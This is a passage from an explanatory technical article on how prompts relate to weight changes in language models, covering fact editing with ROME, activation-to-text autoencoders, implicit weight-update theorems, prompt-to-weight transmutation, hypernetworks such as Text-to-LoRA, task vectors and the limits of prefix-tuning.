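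To change a fact, they used an editing method called ROME, which treats an MLP matrix as an associative memory. The two-weight memory from before shows the principle. To change its answer for (1, 1) from 2 to 3 and leave the other answer at 6, we add 0.5 to both weights, which gives (4.5, −1.5). The edit touches every weight a little and still changes only one answer. ROME makes an edit of this kind to a much larger matrix, in a layer the researcher chooses. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

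$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have scored highest on facts that tracing placed in the edited layer. The correlation between tracing results and edit scores was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

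One reason for the weak correlation is that ROME works nearly everywhere. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this is also a problem for the idea that a fact has its own weights, because edits in many different places can produce the same new answer. Similarly, if a path multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, doubling either weight doubles the output, and we can't tell from the output which weight was changed.

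Tracing and editing also have different goals. Tracing finds the layers whose activations restore the old answer, while an edit only has to make the model produce a new one. Hase and colleagues tested an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing results were related to edit success on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

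A dictionary from phrases to parameters would need one correct entry for each phrase, but for facts, many entries seem to work about equally well. Similarly, a weight change that can replace a prompt may not be the only one that can.

### Translating activations into English and back

Activations might still translate into English by some simple rule, even if parameters don't. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders both rely on something like this assumption, since they describe an activation as a weighted list of tokens or features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tries to translate activations into ordinary sentences, using most of two language models.

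The first part, the verbalizer, is a full copy of the model under study. It receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second part, the reconstructor, is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, which was two thirds of the way up in the main experiments. It reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers trained the two together, rewarding the verbalizer with reinforcement learning when the reconstruction came close. They measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

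$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. After a first stage of training on summaries of the text, the autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised the scores to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

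English can carry much of the content of an activation, but dozens of nonlinear layers separate the words from the reconstructed vector, and only the last step is linear. A simpler translation might still exist, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from full models and did not look for the smallest translator that would work. The descriptions usually have the right general theme but also contain false details. When a text is about Korean historical records, for example, the description might name a source that the text never mentions.

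The translation works well enough to change what a model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference between the two resulting vectors to the activation. The new rhyme appeared in about half of the attempts, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", though some completions were garbled.

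In another test, the prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of that prompt made Claude give odd numbers more often. The edited words didn't mention odd or even numbers, so the new vector must have changed how the model responded to the rest of the prompt. This result is hard to explain if each word makes a fixed contribution to each reply.

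The Anthropic team behind much of this work has moved away from trying to break models down completely into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the change mainly to the immediate needs of safety work, so it is not a judgment about whether a complete breakdown is possible.

### Rewording an instruction

If a dictionary mapped each word to a fixed effect, replacing "state" with "give" would shift the score of "big" by the same amount in every instruction, because the two entries would always differ by the same vector. If synonyms also had nearly equal entries, rewording an instruction would hardly matter.

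Wording can matter a great deal, as FLAN-UL2's exam scores and the uneven results of different antonym prompts showed. But neither study tested the same change of wording in different instructions, so it remains unknown whether a given change has a constant effect.

Researchers who edit models use paraphrases to test whether an edit changed the fact or only one way of stating it. After an edit to "Paris is located in", Hase and colleagues also use the rewrite score's formula to measure how much the new answer's probability rises for "Paris is situated in". The paraphrases in their dataset also follow unrelated text, so a low score can mean either that the edit depends on the wording or that the unrelated text interfered.

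A transformer can map very different wordings to similar vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the verbalizer's descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, even though the French version shares few words with the original. However, these texts describe activations rather than give instructions, and the reconstructor had been trained to recover the vector.

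Similar vectors do not guarantee the same reply. The reconstruction score averages over everything in the activation, while the next token depends on a comparison between a few logits. If "big" has a logit of 5.0 and "little" has 4.9, a paraphrase that lowers the logit of "big" by 0.2 makes "little" the most probable answer and leaves almost everything else in the vector unchanged.

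## When a prompt can be rewritten as a change of weights

For any single query, some change in the weights provably has exactly the same effect as putting the instruction in the prompt. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this change. This result is the strongest reason for saying that text corresponds to parameters, although there is no fixed mapping from words to weights.

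### The weight change for one query

Suppose the model is processing "small". Let $a$ be the MLP's input vector when the prompt contains only "small", and $a + d$ the input vector when the antonym instruction comes first. The instruction can affect this position only through attention, so $d$ is its whole effect there.

The MLP starts by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. With the instruction in the prompt, the result is $W(a+d) = Wa + Wd$. To get the same result without the instruction, we need to add a matrix $M$ to $W$ so that $Ma = Wd$. One matrix that does this is:

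$$\Delta W = \frac{W d\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying it by $a$ gives $Wd$, because $a^{\top}a = \lVert a\rVert^2$. The rest of the MLP then receives the same input as before, so it produces the same output, however nonlinear it is. The formula works for any nonzero $a$.

The matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, like the edits that ROME makes to change a fact. Dherin and colleagues prove that it has the smallest sum of squared entries of the many matrices $M$ that satisfy $Ma = Wd$, because it maps every vector at right angles to $a$ to zero.

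Here is a case with two dimensions and two queries. The instruction adds the same vector, $d = (1, 1)$, to both:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wd = \begin{pmatrix}3\\ 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_{\text{small}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_{\text{tall}} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The formula gives two different weight changes:

$$\Delta W_{\text{small}} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{tall}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1.5\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

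For "small", the changed matrix gives (5, 1), the same result as applying $W$ to $a + d = (2, 1)$. For "tall", both calculations give (5, 3). But using the change for "small" on "tall" gives (2, 2), which is what the model computes for "tall" with no instruction.

So one instruction needs a different weight change for each query, even when it adds the same vector to both. A simpler fix in this example is to add $Wd$ to the MLP's constants and leave the matrix alone. That would work for every query if $d$ were constant, but in a real model $d$ varies because the heads compute their attention proportions from the query's own vector.

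### Longer prompts and deeper models

In a real transformer, $d$ also travels past the MLP in the residual stream, so the full theorem includes a second change, which adds $d$ to the constants at the MLP's output. The patched first layer then gives the second layer the right input, the same two changes work there, and so on through the remaining layers. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a 10-layer transformer they had trained on linear regression. The ordinary and patched runs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth.

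*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original result to every position in the sequence, to later layers and to blocks with normalisation. Its experiments also use simple regression tasks.

Every token after the instruction needs its own weight change at every layer, so a 100-token reply from a 16-layer model would require 1,600 changed matrices. Computing them saves no work, since finding $d$ means running the model both with and without the instruction. Dherin and colleagues call the changes "implicit" because the model never computes them.

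The theorem also holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, and for other architectures that read a context, such as recurrent networks. If an untrained model responds to the antonym instruction with gibberish, an exact weight change produces the same gibberish without the instruction. The equivalence follows from matrix multiplication, so it cannot explain why a trained model answers "big".

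Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive weight changes from adding tokens to a prompt as a form of gradient descent, the method used to adjust weights in training. They concede that any sequence of additive changes fits this description if one chooses a suitable loss for each step. Their regression experiments give stronger support for the comparison. When the prompt consisted of solved examples, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning the model on those examples, and reduced the error similarly. They did not make this comparison for a language model or a written instruction.

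Simplified attention comes closest to giving each piece of text its own parameters. If a head skips the softmax step, the effect of the instruction on a query $q$ is:

$$d = \Big(\sum_{y} v_y k_y^{\top}\Big)\,q$$

The sum runs over the instruction's tokens, with their keys $k_y$ and values $v_y$. Each token contributes a matrix that does not depend on the query. The same token can contribute different matrices in different instructions, because in every layer after the first, its key and value depend on the tokens before it.

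Softmax removes this additivity because all tokens share a fixed total of attention. According to Dherin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 that a prompt cannot be converted exactly into fixed weights in standard architectures. Dherin and colleagues offer their own theorem as a counterpoint because it changes the MLP weights, not the attention weights. The two results don't really conflict, since the weight update in Dherin and colleagues' theorem is exact only for the query it was computed for.

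### One change for every query

To replace a prompt permanently, a weight change has to work for new queries. The usual approach is to look for the single matrix that comes closest to the right result over a sample of queries.

In the two-dimensional example, adding the two matrices gives one that works for both "small" and "tall". If a third query, "hot", has the vector (1, 2), the combined matrix shifts its result by (6, 2), twice the required (3, 1). The matrix with the smallest total squared error over all three queries gives "small" and "tall" two thirds of the shift they need and "hot" four thirds.

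Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, turn this compromise into a procedure for language models. For $n$ vectors $a_i$ with instruction effects $d_i$, the best matrix and the best constant vector are:

$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} W d_i\, a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

The method runs the model on each example with the instruction and records the attention outputs at every layer. It then runs the model without the instruction, using the weights as patched so far, and adjusts each layer to bring its attention outputs closer to the recorded ones. Both runs include the model's answer, so the method needs answered examples as well as the text of the instruction.

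The vector $\delta$ is an average difference between runs with and without an instruction, much like the steering vectors of Stolfo and colleagues. Mazzawi and colleagues regard this as a justification for using such averages. But the mean minimises squared error for any set of vectors, so $\delta$ can be the best constant vector by that measure and still not be good enough.

They tested the procedure on an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, using five or ten examples per task:

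| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Patched weights, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word into English | 97% | 93% |
| Translate a Spanish word into English | 98% | 95% |
| Match countries and capitals | 79% | 48% |

The arithmetic result is the best score from any of ten steps, each tested on 20 new problems. The translation figures measure similarity of meaning, not the share of correct words. The models were also tested on rewriting toxic comments politely. The patched model removed as much toxicity as the prompted one, but its rewrites were less similar to the reference versions, scoring 62 compared with 68.

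The sharpest limit appeared when the prompt contained new information, a made-up list of keys and values. The researchers folded the list into the weights and then asked for a value. Some test questions used the same templates as the examples behind the patch, and others expressed the same request differently, such as asking what the list stores under a key:

| Entries in the list | Same wording | New wording |
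|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83% |
| 8 | 99% | 79% |
| 16 | 98% | 53% |
| 32 | 91% | 43% |

With the list in the prompt, the unpatched model scored 100 per cent at every size. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting. This could happen because the best matrix in the formula is unique only if the vectors $a_i$ span the whole space, which requires at least as many vectors as dimensions. A few short examples may supply fewer, and then many matrices fit the examples perfectly but give different results on new wordings.

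Learned weight changes can also be converted into changes of activations. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) replaces them with vectors added to the layer outputs at all token positions, and accuracy stays nearly the same. The two kinds of change can therefore be interchangeable over a limited range of inputs.

### Networks that translate descriptions into weights

The methods described so far compute a new weight change for each instruction by running the model on examples. A hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network, can learn to produce the weight change directly from the instruction. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used a hypernetwork to produce small extra modules for a text-to-text model, and *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) converted instructions into low-rank updates.

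A low-rank update, or LoRA, represents the change to a weight matrix as a product $\Delta W = BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, a rank-8 update has 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million, which makes it feasible for a network to output a complete set.

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is the best-known system of this kind. It turns a short description of a task into a LoRA in one pass. A text encoder converts the description into a vector. The hypernetwork combines this with vectors that identify the part of the model to adapt, and outputs the two thin matrices for that part. According to The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*, the three versions of the hypernetwork have 5, 34 and 55 million parameters, far fewer than the language model they adapt.

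Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork in two ways. In the first, it learns to reproduce existing LoRAs. In the second, the hypernetwork generates a LoRA, the language model uses that LoRA to answer questions, and training adjusts the hypernetwork to improve the answers. The second method generalised better to new tasks.

The main experiments used 479 tasks with 128 solved examples each, according to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 55.8 per cent on ten reasoning benchmarks with a plain prompt, 60.6 per cent with the task description added, and 67.7 per cent with a LoRA generated from the description.

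The generated weights beat ordinary prompting by 7.1 points, but most of that gain seems to come from the extra training. A single LoRA trained on all 479 tasks together, which doesn't change with the description, reached 66.3 per cent, and tailoring the update to the text added only 1.4 points. The result therefore doesn't show that weights express a description better than a prompt can. On eight of the benchmarks, LoRAs trained for each task scored highest, at 75.8 per cent, compared with 73.9 for Text-to-LoRA and 71.9 for the single shared LoRA.

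The description does have some effect. Charakorn and colleagues report lower scores when they gave the hypernetwork descriptions that did not match the benchmark.

### Unfamiliar tasks

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAGen*, tested how well such systems cope with tasks outside their training set. They compared their own generator with a reimplementation of Text-to-LoRA, using the language model FLAN-T5-large. The average accuracies were as follows:

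| Method | Seven familiar tasks | Six unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No LoRA | 36.8% | 34.7% |
| Text-to-LoRA, reimplemented | 88.7% | 35.2% |
| LoRAGen | 96.0% | 40.2% |
| Average of trained LoRAs | 95.8% | Not reported |
| LoRA trained for each task | 96.2% | Not reported |

On unfamiliar tasks, the reimplemented Text-to-LoRA was only half a point better than no LoRA, and LoRAGen added about five points. The reimplementation's result looks much worse than the original Text-to-LoRA results. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues trained it to reproduce existing LoRAs, the method that generalises less well.

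The high scores on familiar tasks are also weak evidence that the generators use the description. Averaging the trained LoRAs, which requires no description, gave 95.8 per cent, almost the same as LoRAGen. The description seems to have mattered more in a second experiment with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, where averaging gave 70.0 per cent, LoRAGen 72.7 and task-specific LoRAs 74.5.

Huang and colleagues also found that, among LoRAs trained for different tasks, the full updates $\Delta W$ tended to be more alike when the task descriptions were more alike. The thin matrices $A$ and $B$ showed no such relation, because many different pairs multiply to the same $\Delta W$. In one dimension, for example, 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 both equal 6.

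This correlation is some support for a regular relation between language and weights, but not for a linear one. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) spells out how its hypernetwork builds an update from a text vector $h$:

$$A = \tanh(W_A h), \qquad B = \tanh(W_B h), \qquad \Delta W \propto BA$$

For small inputs, tanh is close to the identity, so doubling $h$ roughly doubles both $A$ and $B$ and roughly quadruples their product. The update for the sum of two text vectors is therefore not the sum of their separate updates. LoRAGen is even less like a dictionary. It generates weights from random noise, guided by the description, so the same description can produce different weights each time.

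By late 2026, researchers had extended hypernetworks beyond task descriptions. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) and *SHINE* (2026) convert whole documents into LoRAs, and SHINE's training included 6 billion tokens of text. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the updates for all layers jointly, while Doc-to-LoRA generates them for each layer independently. *Parametric Skills* (2026) and *LatentSkill* (2026) translate written skills for AI agents into weights, and *vSFT* (2026) uses a supervisor's spoken-style feedback to update an agent's weights repeatedly while the agent works. In all of these, a large trained network translates the text into weights.

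### Directions in weight space that add up

Some changes of weights do combine by simple addition. Ilharco and colleagues introduced the best-known kind in 2022 under the name task vectors, here meaning directions in weight space and not activations. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the weights of a pretrained model and $\theta_1$ for its weights after fine-tuning on a task, the task vector is the difference, and one can add several of them to the same starting point:

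$$\tau_1 = \theta_1 - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_1\tau_1 + \lambda_2\tau_2$$

The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each change, and a negative value weakens a behaviour. This method is called task arithmetic. The chat vector, which applies it to instruction tuning, is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model. Adding this vector to another model derived from the same base, such as one trained further on Chinese text, can transfer much of the ability to follow instructions without repeating instruction tuning.

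The earlier two-weight memory shows when such sums work. Its weights, (4, −2), returned 2 for the input (1, 1) and 6 for (1, −1). Adding (0.5, 0.5) to the weights raises the first answer by 1, and adding (0.5, −0.5) raises the second by 1. Adding both changes gives weights of (5, −2) and answers of 3 and 7, as intended, because the changes are at right angles.

Now suppose the second task is to raise the answer for (1, 0) from 4 to 5. Adding (1, 0) to the weights does this on its own. With both changes, the weights become (5.5, −1.5), and the answers are 4 instead of 3 for (1, 1) and 5.5 instead of 5 for (1, 0), because the inputs overlap and each change also affects the other task's answer.

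Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found a similar contrast in real LoRAs. Updates from ordinary fine-tuning on different documents were nearly at right angles to each other, while those generated by the hypernetworks Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE were strongly aligned. To combine several texts, they found it better to merge the hypernetwork's internal vectors and decode the result than to merge the generated updates.

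Task vectors come from training runs, and a phrase does not determine the outcome of a run. With learning rate $\eta$, loss $L$ and a batch of examples $D_s$ at each step, plain gradient descent gives:

$$\tau = -\eta\sum_{s} \nabla L(\theta_s;\,D_s)$$

This formula includes the examples but not the name of the task. Researchers could train a model on a thousand pairs such as "small" and "big" and get an antonym vector without writing the word "antonym". Different pairs, or the same pairs in another order, would give a somewhat different vector, because each step starts from the weights $\theta_s$ that the earlier steps produced. The phrase "give the antonym" is a label people attach to the result. So although two such vectors may combine by addition, this does not imply that the phrases naming them do.

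### What a prefix can do to frozen weights

Every prompt has an equivalent weight change for a given query, but some weight changes may have no equivalent prompt. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) examines this through prefix-tuning, which keeps the weights frozen and trains vectors placed before the input at every layer. A written prompt is a special case of such a prefix, so any limit on what a prefix can do also applies to a written prompt in the same place.

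In a single attention layer, a prefix has little room to act. Consider a prefix that consists of one vector $s$, and let $\alpha_i$ be the share of attention it receives from position $i$. If the head's output there was $t_i$ without the prefix, it becomes:

$$t_i' = \alpha_i\,W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

The prefix takes attention from the other tokens, which shrinks all their contributions by the same factor, and pulls the output towards one fixed vector, $W_V s$. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "small" and 40% to "tall". A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 30% and 20%, so the ratio is still three to two. Changing the head's own matrices could reverse that ratio.

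Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a one-layer transformer trained to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91 per cent accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy. Prefix-tuning reached 0 per cent because the model still attended to the smallest digits first.

A prefix can do much better when the model already has the skill. Another small model had learned to sort in ascending order, sort in descending order, add one to each digit, or add two. Its input did not indicate which task to do, so it chose at random and got each task right about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix raised accuracy on any one of them to between 90 and 98 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model works on all four tasks in parallel, and that the fixed vector from the prefix determines which result the MLP uses.

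In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix could combine skills. The model reached 93 per cent on sorting the digits and then adding one, a task it had never seen. It reached only 1 per cent on replacing each digit with the number of times that digit occurs, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 2, 1, 2. This task needs a kind of counting the model had not learned, though it is not hard for a transformer.

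The limits are less strict in deeper networks. The prefix changes what the first layer writes, and the second layer computes its attention from that. Leaving out the MLP, writing $\mu$ for $W_V s$ and $H$ for the second layer's combined query and key matrix, the new score between positions $i$ and $j$ is proportional to:

$$\begin{aligned}
t_i'^{\top} H\, t_j' ={}& \alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^{\top}H\mu\\
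&+ \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^{\top}H\,t_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^{\top}H\,t_j
\end{aligned}$$

The term $\mu^{\top}H\,t_j$ matters most for instructions, because it can raise the score of some tokens above others. A prefix such as "state its antonym" can therefore make a later head attend more to adjectives. The original comparison between the two tokens, $t_i^{\top}H\,t_j$, still uses the same matrix $H$, whereas fine-tuning could replace it.

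*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the common belief that prefixes cannot alter attention at all. In its experiments on large language models, prefixes changed attention patterns substantially, and longer prefixes changed them more. This is compatible with the formula for one layer, because a long prefix can receive most of the attention, which greatly changes the overall pattern even if the ratios among the other tokens stay the same.

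Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) derive a similar limit from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor that has learned a range of tasks and uses the prompt as evidence about which one it faces. Suppose a model has learned to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything. Whatever flips the prompt contains, the model will treat one bias as the most likely and others as less likely the further they are from it. So no sequence of flips can make it expect a coin that lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time but never 50, and teaching it to expect one would require changing its weights.

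How much a prefix can achieve also depends on whether it consists of words or freely chosen vectors. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign an output token to each input token, but only $V^n$ prompts of $n$ tokens, so a prompt needs at least $V$ tokens to specify every possible assignment. Petrov and colleagues (2023) constructed a transformer in which a single freely chosen vector can specify any assignment by acting as a lookup table that the weights read out. They stress that ordinary pretrained models do not work this way.

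*Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) later showed that prefixes alone can make a frozen model approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, provided the frozen weights are suitable. This doesn't contradict the sorting experiments, where the weights came from training on one task and were not suitable for the other. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text produces them or that the required prefix would correspond to any sentence a person could type.
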